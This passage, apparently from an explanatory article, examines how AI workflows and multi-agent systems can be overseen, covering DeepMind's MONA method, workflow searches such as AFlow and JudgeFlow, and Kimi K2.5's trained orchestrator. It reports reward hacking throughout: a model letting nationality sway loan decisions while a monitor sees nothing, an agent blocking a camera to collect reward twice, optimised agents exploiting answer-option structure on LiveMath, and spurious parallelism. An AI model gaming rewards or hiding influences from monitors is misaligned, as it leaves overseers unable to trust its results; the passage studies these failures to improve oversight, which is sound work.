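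The second task used fictional loan applications. The model summarised each application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the researchers' data, nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. To test whether nationality influenced the model's decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and measured how far the model's score fell. Nationality influenced decisions under ordinary training, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise, but not under MONA. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as it could have without using nationality.

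The third task used a simulated 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera then detects the box and ends the task. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and collect the reward twice. The researchers varied the training horizon, which is the number of steps of reward used to evaluate each action. With a horizon of one step, as in MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera, but it became more likely to learn this as the horizon grew.

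Approval in this task came from a policy that already did the job as intended, so the overseer was ideal until the researchers added random errors to its scores. The errors made the one-step agent less reliable, but a somewhat longer horizon could restore its performance without bringing back the hack. In another test, an agent that started out always blocking the camera stopped doing so under MONA, so the method can remove a hack as well as prevent one.

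The three tasks show that the mechanism works as the theorem predicts. They are weaker evidence about long projects, because the two language-model tasks had only two steps each and the longer task was a small puzzle.

### When approval comes from results

Forecasting whether a step will be useful is hard, and an obvious remedy is to try it and see. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the resulting score as approval for the summary. With this form of approval, nationality again influenced the decisions.

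The frozen copy could not learn to cooperate with the model being trained. But it reacted to summaries in predictable ways, and summaries that exploited those reactions could get more approval. The earlier step was again credited partly for the result of the later decision.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, running roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main weakness |
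|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task without the model | Rejects good steps that the overseer could not build on |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the model carries on | Rejects steps whose value the overseer cannot see |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high reward without mentioning that it would come from a hack |
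| Finishes the task without the model and uses the result | The model can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
| Lets the model finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the model finish the task for real | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases.

The loan result suggests a risk in using data on how plans turned out to improve plan approval. Suppose a company records how users rated the review that each iron plan produced, and retrains its overseer model to predict those ratings. If leading questions raise ratings, the overseer will learn to approve of them, and a model trained on its approval will learn to ask them. The effect is much the same as rewarding the model for high ratings directly, though it takes longer. It is safer to train the overseer on work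 the model had no part in, such as old literature reviews by people, because the model could not have influenced those results.

Keeping results from the overseer also removes evidence that helps against single-step hacking. Liang and colleagues, for example, proposed in 2025 to show raters the simulated consequences of an answer, so that flattering but useless advice would appeal to them less. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this proposal but still prefer that the overseer judge in advance, and they would deal with single-step hacks by other means.

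### What MONA gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns memorised answers. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge and too small for the model to do unacceptable harm in it, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable model.

Training on approval also loses good strategies that the overseer cannot appreciate. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rated it poorly. Penalising it would have no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning perfectly. Where the reward only roughly measures what people want, a baffling step that earns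 a high reward may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

Training on approval instead of outcomes need not lose all the performance, and two theorems in *MONA* show how the result depends on the approval. If approval equals the true future value of a step under the best possible strategy, the method finds that strategy. If it equals the value of taking the step and then handing over to a certain expert, the trained model does at least as well as that expert from any starting point. A model can therefore outperform the expert, although ordinary reinforcement learning will typically reach a higher measured reward.

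Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behavior. A short-sighted learner can take the first half of a hack by accident, because that step happens to look good, and then easily find the second half. Looking further ahead doesn't always earn more reward, either. In one small decision problem that Farquhar and colleagues constructed, looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead earns −91. They argue that accidental hacks are much less dangerous than planned ones, which seems reasonable, but they haven't proved it.

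MONA's creators did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could usually still detect and patch those systems' reward hacks. They intended it for models whose reward hacks people would miss.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, criticised the same basic idea in 2023, before it was called MONA. He accepts that it stops training from slowly strengthening harmful habits that overseers miss. He mainly doubts whether a model trained this way could accomplish anything difficult.

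Such a model learns to propose whatever will look best to the overseer, and it is not rewarded if the project succeeds. Only the overseer's approval can push it towards success, so the overseer must recognise the one useful step among many that sound equally sensible. For example, a model that has read 40 papers on iron might propose comparing the recruitment dates of two trials because they may report on the same patients. An overseer who has not read the papers has no reason to prefer this check to many others. Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge, because their value depends on what the model has already worked out and what it has yet to resolve. Byrnes expects that judging such steps well would require the overseer to repeat much of the work.

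One reply is that the model can supply the missing context about the two trials itself, since MONA allows it to argue for a step before the overseer scores it. But this would also reward persuasive explanations, which makes single-step hacking more likely. Another reply is that developers can put a lot of resources into each judgement, because they need approval only during training. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it could come from a tournament or an entire research project. Neither reply has been properly tested. In a two-step task the overseer has all the relevant context, so the experiments don't test Byrnes's point about long projects.

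Byrnes also doubts that short-sighted training reliably produces a short-sighted model. To predict what an overseer will like, a model has to anticipate consequences, and it may come to pursue some of those consequences for their own sake. Training would preserve or even strengthen such goals as long as they led to steps the overseer liked. They would become visible only in an unfamiliar situation where they conflicted with approval, and by then it could be too late to correct them.

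Holden Karnofsky, whose version of the idea Byrnes was examining, agrees that this could happen. He thinks a model is more likely to go wrong because its training rewarded unintended results, the problem that approval addresses. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that a model might pursue hacks because of traits it acquired elsewhere in training. So the disagreement is mostly about how likely such goals are, and the theorem cannot settle that.

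Byrnes limited his conclusions to systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning and warned that they might not apply to language models. A language model learns a good deal about planning from human writing before reinforcement learning starts, so it might need to learn less from approval than he assumes.

### An extension with a learned overseer

The ideal overseer is the least realistic part of the camera task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on recorded attempts. One estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behavior, the other how likely it was to belong to the hack, and the difference between the two estimates served as approval.

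Heath first confirmed the original contrast between ordinary training and MONA in DeepMind's released data for a neural-network version of the task. An agent with ordinary training hacked the reward in 91.5% of attempts and did the job properly in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the agent never hacked and did the job properly in 99.9%. The best agent with learned approval also never hacked, but it did the job properly in only 11.9%.

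This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back. The design also needs examples labelled as hacks, whereas much of MONA's appeal is that it doesn't require anyone to recognise a hack.

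### Can a model judge a proposal?

Training requires a score for every step of every attempt, far more than people could provide. In both of DeepMind's language-model tasks, a fixed Gemini model scored the first step. It only had to judge whether a test was correct or whether a summary mentioned nationality. Judging whether a plan is promising is much less clear-cut than either of these.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals a researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, a researcher who felt confident about both had scored one at least two points above the other.

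Scores from other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. Guessing would give 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs, a model that guesses could easily score 10 points higher or lower. Fable 5 was the only model to score above that range, by a narrow margin.

Greater general ability has not fixed this so far. Sarah Wang's November 2026 rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, also found two other newer models close to chance. The test is so small that a score below 50% may be bad luck, but none of the three models improved on Fable 5.

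Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same setup, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A reviewer of task plans should care whether a plan answers the request, but the same tendency could lead a model to prefer a plan that echoes the user's wording over one that would work.

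Fable 5 did benefit from thinking longer, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. Seeing examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often picked up crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

The comparison favors people less than the 77% figure suggests. The researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time before discussion. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for confident judgements, and it reached 77% only when these were further limited to large differences in score. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers could talk to each other but the models could not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their views.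 Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, too little time for a considered opinion.

A research proposal is also harder to judge than most task plans. People can disagree for years about which research is worth doing, but anyone who knows the subject can see that an iron plan has no step for checking bias. So *TASTE* probably understates how well models would find missing steps. It also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would succeed.

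*SoundnessBench* (2026) comes closer to approving or rejecting plans, because it tests whether a model can judge if a single proposal is sound. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then accepted only 74.4% of the sound proposals. If 10% of plans were unsound, the model with the stricter prompt would reject about 29% of all plans, and four in five of those rejections would be mistakes. The model is old by now, and newer ones may do better.

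Models also write proposals that look better than they are. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with papers the same research communities later published. In blind expert reviews, the models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. An approver swayed by good presentation would miss this weakness. *TastyBench*, an early-stage study, found models poor at predicting which of two papers would collect citations faster, though it cautions that citations may be a flawed measure of quality.

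By contrast, Claude Code's automatic check stopped most dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Whether a command is destructive is a fairly definite question, and models seem to be much better at approving or rejecting actions on such questions.

### When the approver and the planner share errors

Suppose 10% of a model's plans are flawed, and an approver catches 80% of the flawed ones. Then 2% of all plans are flawed but approved. Now suppose half of the flawed plans rest on a false belief that the approver shares, such as the belief that more iron never hurts, and the approver catches none of them. If it still catches 80% of the other flawed plans, 6% of all plans are flawed but approved.

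Training on the approver's scores makes this worse. It penalises the flaws that the approver catches, so these become rarer, but shared flaws go unpenalised and remain. Eventually the approver may be unable to recognise most of the flawed plans that are left. It will then approve nearly everything, which looks like success, and the 80% catch rate from before training will no longer be a good guide to how many flawed plans it catches. Training may also make shared flaws more common if plans that contain them happen to score higher.

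An approver model from another company helps only where it can judge the plans and its errors differ from the planner's. *TASTE* covered models from eight developers, and nearly all of the models scored close to chance. People can check a sample of approved plans, but they will catch flaws that both models miss only if they know something the models don't, as a doctor might on a medical question.

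The theorem about incentives requires only that approval not depend on what happens later, so shared errors alone do not invalidate it. A planner trained under MONA with a poor approver has no incentive to set up a multi-step hack, but it may learn to write bad plans.

Using a copy of the planner as the approver adds another risk, because the copy may be unusually good at predicting what the planner will do next, including any hack. If it scores a step by how much reward it expects to follow, it may approve the first step of a hack because it predicts that the hack will earn a high reward. The prediction market in DeepMind's list has the same weakness. Developers can tell the copy to score how desirable the outcome would be rather than how much reward it would earn, but they then depend on the copy's judgement of what they want.

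## What changes when an automatic search writes the workflow?

An automatic search tries many versions of a workflow on test problems and keeps the ones that score well. The resulting workflow is program code, so people can read it once and then keep it unchanged, and it restricts the order of steps as strictly as an engineer's workflow does. But its steps were selected because they raised a score that may have been flawed.

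### How AFlow searches

The standard example is *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which treats a workflow as a Python program that calls models and can contain loops and branches. The search may change the prompts and the code, but not the executor model or its settings. It can also use ready-made building blocks, such as one that chooses among several answers and one that runs code against tests.

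The developers supply problems with known answers and set a fifth of them aside for the search. AFlow runs a nearly empty workflow on these five times and keeps the problems on which the score varied most. It then repeats the following cycle up to 20 times:

1. Choose an earlier workflow to improve, either the empty one or one of the three best so far.
2. Show a model the workflow's code, the changes tried on it before and whether they helped, and a log of its answers beside the right ones. The model proposes one change.
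3. Run the new workflow on the search problems five times and average the scores.
4. Record whether the change helped, for use in later proposals.

The choice in step 1 is partly random. With n candidates, AFlow picks workflow i, which has score sᵢ, with probability

λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where s_max is the best score so far. The first term gives every candidate some chance, however badly it scored, and α controls how strongly the second term favours high scores. This is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, the method Go programs use to decide which moves to explore. Here each point in the tree is a complete workflow and each branch is one change.

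On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the helpful changes either added a building block or improved a prompt. Adding a review step that altered answers without reasoning made the workflow worse, as did adding a step that rephrased each problem but focused too heavily on discounts.

With GPT-4o-mini as the executor, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3% on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and question answering. The best hand-designed method averaged 76.0% and a single call to the model 72.8%. The gain over a single call was larger where the single call left more problems unsolved. On GSM8K, the workflow raised the score from 92.7% to 93.5%, while on hard MATH problems it raised the score from 48.6% to 56.2%.

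### What succeeded it

Later systems replaced different parts of AFlow. *A²Flow* (2025) derives the building blocks from examples, so nobody has to define them. In *BayesFlow*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build a workflow one step at a time and complete each partial version in several ways to estimate how promising it is. They remark that earlier search methods often did no better than random sampling. In *FlowBank*, Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that the workflows AFlow discards often solve problems that the one it selects misses, so FlowBank keeps a small set of workflows and predicts which one suits each question. A reviewer then has to read several workflows and the program that chooses among them.

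More recently, general-purpose agents have run the search themselves. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes a single agent that decides what to test, which edits to make and when to start again, with no fixed search procedure around it. In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave coding agents running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol between $5 and $25 to improve a smaller agent. The coding agents outscored the published methods for optimising skills (folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load) on all five benchmarks. Advice on how to search didn't consistently help them.

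### Hand-written workflows, agent loops and learned workflows

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, compared engineers' workflows with agents on 19 tasks, including tax calculations, murder mysteries and work with medical records. The agents chose each tool call after receiving the result of the last one. Both designs had the same tools, including "pseudo-tools", which look like ordinary tools but pass a subtask to a separate model call that receives only the information it needs. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the model throughout.

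| | Average accuracy | Cost per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written workflow | 64% | $0.70 |
| Agent loop | 56% | $1.66 |
| Single model call without tools | 47% | $0.44 |

The workflow was cheaper than the agent loop on every task and more accurate on 12 of the 19. It scored 50% on the tax task, compared with 15% for the loop. The loop did better on the other seven, including date calculations (93% against 84%) and retail customer service (56% against 52%).

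Dividing the work sometimes lowered the score. Kumar and colleagues tuned the prompt for a single call, which then averaged 56%, as good as the agent loop. On questions about a table of penguins, the single call scored 98%, while the hand-written workflow scored 63%. But the single call scored zero on the medical records task, which requires tools.

The comparison is probably biased towards the workflows. People had spent weeks tuning them, whereas the loop ran on a default prompt and often failed because it called tools incorrectly. A stronger model would make fewer of these errors, and in software repair, agents overtook pipelines within a year. The result therefore supports fixed workflows for tasks whose steps someone can work out in advance, but it is weaker evidence about open-ended work.

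The same researchers then had models write the workflows, using two methods. In code distillation, a coding model writes several candidate programs, runs them on training examples, keeps the best and tries to fix its failures over several rounds. The program can decline to answer, and the system then calls a model instead. The other method edits the code repeatedly. Each time, Gemini 3.1 Pro receives the current code, a sample of failures and the history of earlier edits, and proposes a new version. The system accepts the edit if training accuracy rises, or if it stays level and accuracy on a second set of examples rises.

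They tested both methods on eight of the tasks. Some runs also used learned pseudo-tools. To make these, a model labels the reasoning steps in records of past attempts and turns the five most common kinds into reusable calls.

| Workflow | Pseudo-tools | Accuracy, all eight tasks | Accuracy, three MuSR tasks | Cost per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Hand-written | 55% | 62% | $0.49 |
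| Agent loop | Hand-written | 44% | 43% | $1.15 |
| Agent loop | Learned | 54% | 71% | $11.17 |
| Code distillation | Hand-written | 67% | 64% | $0.42 |
| Code distillation | Learned | 65% | 61% | $0.59 |
| Edited from the hand-written workflow | Hand-written | 62% | 67% | $0.49 |
| Edited from a model's first draft | Hand-written | 69% | 73% | $0.32 |
| Edited from a model's first draft | Learned | 76% | 68% | $0.55 |

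The costs are averages over all eight tasks. Kumar and colleagues give higher averages for the learned workflows because they leave out tasks on which a workflow made no model calls.

Much of the improvement came from trip planning, meeting planning and a task about basketball contract rules. Some of the learned workflows for these tasks were plain Python programs, sometimes hundreds of steps long, that extracted facts from the text by pattern matching and then searched for a solution. Accuracy on trip planning rose from 21% to as high as 100%. The researchers saw no such shortcuts on the three MuSR tasks, which are reasoning puzzles. There, the best learned workflow beat the hand-written one by 11 points, and code distillation made little difference. The scores for edited workflows are also somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever version did best on the same examples used to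 report them.

Kumar and colleagues call the programs without model calls "reward hacking", in quotation marks. Whether the term fits depends on what the designers wanted. A program that finds a valid trip by trying the combinations may be the better solution, and most of the programs without model calls also worked on new problems from the same benchmark. But a program that relies on the benchmark's phrasing could fail if a user words the request differently.

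### Assigning blame to parts of a workflow

A score for the whole workflow gives little information about which part to change, so Ought's developers read records of failed runs until they found the first bad step. *JudgeFlow* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model for this instead. It builds workflows from three kinds of block: sequences of operations, loops and branches. After each failed run, a judge model receives the question, the right answer and every block's output, and ranks the blocks from most to least responsible for the failure.

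The system adds up each block's ranks over all failures and selects the block with the lowest total. Suppose a workflow has two blocks and fails ten times, and the judge ranks the first block as most at fault in seven of the failures. The first block's total is 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13 and the second's is 17, so the optimiser works on the first. It can modify the block, remove it or add another one next to it. In one GSM8K run, the first block wrote three candidate solutions and the second wrote a program to produce the final answer. The judge ranked the first block as most at fault more often, and the optimiser inserted a block between them to refine the candidates.

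With GPT-4o-mini, JudgeFlow averaged 82.2% on four mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 80.8% for the next-best method and 78.7% for AFlow. In one round on GSM8K, the judging cost only $0.01, while running the workflow cost $0.45.

Adding up ranks cancels out the judge's random mistakes but not a consistent bias. If the judge tends to blame the last block because the wrong answer appears there, more failures will make the wrong diagnosis look more certain. Ma and colleagues compared complete systems and didn't check the judge's verdicts against known causes, so some of the gain may come from the block structure.

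### Starting from records of past work

Many organisations already have records of how people or agents did a task, and *FlowScout* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts its search for a workflow from them. Each record contains a request, a good result and the log of tool calls that led to it. Process-mining software extracts the most common pattern of calls, including any branches and repeats. FlowScout adds a model call at the start to interpret the request and another at the end to write the response. It then improves this workflow by tree search for up to 30 rounds.

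Half of the score that guides the search comes from a model that grades the final result. The other half measures how closely the workflow's tool calls match those in the record. It is the number of calls that match in order, with the same tool and arguments, divided by the length of the longer list. If the record has three calls and the workflow makes those three and one more, it gets 3/4 on this measure.

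Hao and colleagues tested FlowScout on requests about finance, sports, travel and weather, with GPT-4o-mini carrying out the work.

| | Match with recorded tool calls | Graded result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| AFlow | Makes no tool calls | 0.62 |
| FlowScout | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Across ten repeats of the same requests, FlowScout's results also varied less, by 62% relative to the agent loop and 28% relative to AFlow. Its workflows cost at least 24% more to run than either. The comparison with AFlow is weak evidence about the two search methods, because AFlow's workflows had no access to real tools on tasks that needed them.

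When a workflow is scored on how well it matches past records, it loses points for differing from them, even if it is a better way of doing the task. If none of an organisation's past iron reviews asked about a blood test, the mined pattern won't include that question, and a workflow that adds it will match the records less well.

FlowScout's workflows also specify when to call a tool but not which one. A model chooses the tool during the run, and the finance tasks had 341 to choose from. Someone who approves the workflow diagram therefore doesn't know what each tool-calling step will do, unless the developers also restrict the choice at each step.

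### Steps that nobody can explain

An engineer can usually explain why a step is in a workflow. When a search writes the workflow, the reason can be hard to find, as in AFlow's best workflow for MATH. This workflow generates four solutions and then chooses among them. The first comes from a program whose result a model writes up, the second from a prompt for a "comprehensive" step-by-step solution, and the last two from a similar prompt used twice. One prompt includes instructions to describe diagrams and comment on the significance of the result, although only the final answer counts towards the score. These instructions may help the model reason, or they may have no effect and remain only because the search added them along with a useful change.

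Some systems prompt the model that proposes a change to explain it. *AgentFactory* (2026) prompts for the reasons behind a design, and Kumar and colleagues save the explanation for each edit with the code. These explanations help a reader, but they are predictions made before the test. An edit is kept because the score went up, possibly for a reason other than the one the model gave.

An automatic search can also leave out a step that the workflow needs, because the step never affected the score. Suppose one in 200 questions about iron comes from someone with too much iron, and the workflow avoids giving that person harmful advice only if it asks about blood tests. A set of 70 examples, the size Kumar and colleagues used for some of their searches, has a 0.995⁷⁰ ≈ 70% chance of containing no such person. In that case, adding the step wouldn't improve the score, and neither would restoring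 it if another edit removed it. An engineer might include the step after one conversation with a doctor.

Optimising for a score can also reward the wrong behaviour, and AGL-SKILL has the clearest example. Its LiveMath benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about theorems. Most of the optimised agents answered some questions using only the structure of the answer options and called the model for the rest. The average score rose from 26% to 65%, about twice the best published result. The final test used questions that the optimiser had never seen, but they had the same weakness, so the test did not reveal the problem. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, almost every optimiser replaced the model with a fixed program, and the agents scored 99.8%. Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that such solutions raise the score without making the agent better in any general sense.

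Workflows may become less safe if the score used to select them ignores safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied whether self-improving systems, including AFlow, become less safe. They report harmful side effects in all four kinds of self-improvement they examined, including workflow search.

### Reviewing a searched workflow

Kumar and colleagues leave the auditing of learned workflows to future research, but their results and the LiveMath case suggest that a reviewer should consider the score before the code. A reviewer who first asks how a workflow could score well in an unacceptable way knows what to look for in the code, such as a step that reads the answer options without the question. The reviewer should also check the running cost, because a workflow that has become almost free has probably stopped using the model. That may be fine, but someone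 should decide so deliberately.

To check what a step does, the reviewer can remove it and rerun the tests. If the score stays the same and nobody can give another reason for the step, the reviewer can delete it. An eight-step workflow would need eight extra test runs, or $3.60 at JudgeFlow's $0.45 each. Engineers' workflows need this test too. Ought found that one of its sensible-looking lines of reasoning about placebos contributed almost nothing. Steps that protect against rare cases need a different test, using examples written for those cases. For instance, twenty questions from people with too much iron would show whether the workflow ever asks about blood tests.

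The winning workflow's score needs checking on new problems, because picking the best of many candidates favors those that scored well by luck. Suppose each of 20 workflows is right 60% of the time and is tested on a different set of 100 problems. The best score will be about 69% on average. Using the same problems for every workflow, as these searches do, reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. When Kumar and colleagues searched automatically over combinations of methods and models, the winner on medical calculations fell from 78% on the examples used for selection to 42% on new ones. On the basketball task, the winner fell from 90% to 70%.

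New problems from the same benchmark would not have exposed the LiveMath shortcut. To find such a shortcut, the reviewer has to change the feature the workflow might be exploiting, for instance by rewriting the wrong answer options or rewording the requests. Real user requests are an even better test, if someone can supply the right answers.

Approval of a workflow found by search should apply to a particular version of its code, prompts, tools and executor model. Changing only the model can change how well the workflow performs. In Zhang and colleagues' programming tests, a workflow that AFlow found using DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7% with that model but 90.8% with GPT-4o-mini. A separate search using GPT-4o-mini found a different workflow that scored 94.7% with that model. If the search keeps running after deployment, it produces new versions that nobody has reviewed, though a reviewer who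 knows the old version can start with the lines that changed.

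## What is left to check when a model learns to divide the work itself?

A workflow found by search is a program, so a reviewer can read it before it handles a real task. If developers train a model to divide work, there is no such program to read. The model divides each task anew, often while the work is under way, and what it learned about dividing work is stored only in its weights.

The best-documented example is Kimi K2.5, a model with a mode called Agent Swarm that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in early 2026. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys the field up to May 2026. Of the developers whose industrial systems it covers, only Moonshot disclosed training its orchestrator by reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their coding products run agents in parallel, but not whether they train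 models to do this.

### What the orchestrator decides

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator with ordinary tools for searching, browsing and running code, plus two special ones. The orchestrator uses one to create a subagent, writing its name and standing instructions, and the other to send that subagent a task. The subagent works separately and returns a single message when it finishes.

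The orchestrator therefore decides whether to divide the work, how many subagents to create, what each should do and how to combine their answers. For the iron question, it might create a "trial finder", a "bias checker" and a "side-effects researcher", or do everything itself. According to Kimi's announcement, a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls, with no predefined roles or workflow. The next version, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

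Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen earlier versions of the model, and the training treated their answers as part of the environment. Moonshot did this because training everything together was unstable and because the final result is a poor guide to which part deserves credit, since a subagent can make a mistake even when the final answer is right, or do good work when it is wrong.

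Freezing the subagents also helps a supervisor, because they cannot develop a private code with the orchestrator during this training. The orchestrator's instructions have to make sense to a model that learned to read ordinary language elsewhere. The orchestrator may still learn wording that works for reasons a reader wouldn't guess. In DeepMind's loan experiment, training could exploit the way a frozen copy of the model reacted to summaries.

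### A reward with temporary bonuses

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures success on the whole task. The term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it when those subagents complete their subtasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ start above zero and fall to zero during training.

Without a bonus for parallel work, the orchestrator can end up doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. An untrained orchestrator may divide work badly at first, so it gets more reward for working alone and never gets enough practice to learn when dividing would help. The bonus adds reward for parallel work, so the orchestrator keeps dividing tasks during training.

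The orchestrator can earn that bonus by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism and treats as reward hacking. The bonus for finished subtasks discourages the orchestrator from creating subagents that never complete anything. But a finished subtask may still be wrong or pointless, so an orchestrator could earn both bonuses by asking 20 subagents to define "iron".

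The bonuses have to be phased out because they can favour a worse way of doing the task. Suppose a single agent answers a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time and a swarm 75% of the time. If creating subagents earns a bonus of 0.1, the swarm's expected reward is 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the single agent, so training favours the swarm. Once the bonus reaches zero, the swarm's expected reward falls to 0.75 and training favours the single agent. Moonshot has not published its schedule for reducing the bonuses, and Zhang found no theory of how fast such bonuses should fall. If they fall too abruptly, the orchestrator may return to working alone.

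Moonshot also limited the time a run could take, using a measure called critical steps. For each stage, the measure adds the orchestrator's steps to those of its slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 15 steps would reduce this to 16. Adding a useless subagent that takes five steps would change nothing, so the measure neither rewards nor penalises it.

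The developers also influenced the structure by writing training tasks that were hard to finish in sequence within the limits, such as searches across many independent sources. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel, but the tasks favoured it. So the model proposes ways to divide the work and training selects among these divisions by measured results, although people chose the tasks, the time measure and the early bonuses. No part of the reward depends on whether a person would find the division sensible.

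### How much the swarm gained

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 alone | Kimi K2.5 swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Moonshot designed its own benchmark to favour parallel work, so the large gain on that benchmark is unsurprising.

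Much of the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp may come from having more room for history rather than from dividing the work skilfully. A single agent can run out of room for its history on a long search, while each subagent starts with an empty one. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The published comparison is also with single agents, so it does not show how the learned division would compare with one written by an engineer.

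### What the record contains

A learned division of work still leaves a detailed record, because the orchestrator can create a subagent only by calling a tool. Zhang calls the full record an orchestration trace. It is a graph of events, such as creating a subagent, sending a message, calling a tool, returning a result and combining results, with links showing which event led to which.

| What a supervisor might ask | What the record can provide |
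|---|---|
| Who received which subtask? | The subagent's name and assignment |
| What were the instructions? | The exact text |
| What did the subagent do? | Its tool calls, if the software saves them |
| What came back? | The returned message and any files |
| Why did the orchestrator divide the work this way? | At most, the reasons it wrote down |
| Does a subagent's name describe its role? | Evidence to compare with the name, but no answer |
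| Would a single agent have done as well? | Nothing, without another run |

An example in *Kimi K2.5* shows how much of this a person can follow. A user asked for a web page about 24 hours of video from a game, stored in 32 files. The orchestrator created one subagent per file and told each one what to look for and where to save its analysis. After reading the results, it created nine more subagents to extract short clips. One of these received the source file, the start and end times and the command to run, so a supervisor could check its subtask in seconds.

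The orchestrator also wrote that it used a subagent for each video because a file of instructions recommended parallel subagents for large videos. That written rule, which someone could inspect and change, may explain the division better than anything learned in training. When there is no such rule, the model's stated reason is hard to verify. The reward depends on the result, so training does not directly encourage accurate explanations.

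Even a complete record can't show whether creating a subagent helped. Suppose an orchestrator answers 100 easy questions alone and gets 90 right, then divides 100 hard ones and gets 60 right. The lower score could be due to the harder questions rather than to dividing them. To measure the effect of dividing, someone has to return to the moment before each division, prevent it and let the run continue. If the orchestrator then gets only 45 of the hard questions right, dividing them produced 15 more correct answers. Zhang makes the general point that records cannot identify the effect of a choice at a given moment unless they include comparable runs in which the orchestrator chose otherwise.

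*E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) presents a training method that already generates such comparisons. It trains an orchestrator that repeatedly sets an intermediate goal, plans subtasks for it and assigns them to frozen executors. The training program keeps the history up to one decision, samples a different decision and reruns everything after it. A supervisor could use the same procedure as an audit, at least for tasks that can safely run twice.

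Supervisors may have less to read in future systems. Zhang's survey includes LatentMAS, in which agents exchange streams of numbers instead of text. It improved results by 14.6% without any training. A supervisor could still see which agent contacted which, but not the content of their messages.

### Judging the division from the record

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models work as orchestrators. Its 400 examples cover eight kinds of task, including finding the cause of a computer failure and writing a long survey article. The orchestrator could not use tools or answer by itself. It had to create subagents and choose a model for each from a fixed pool.

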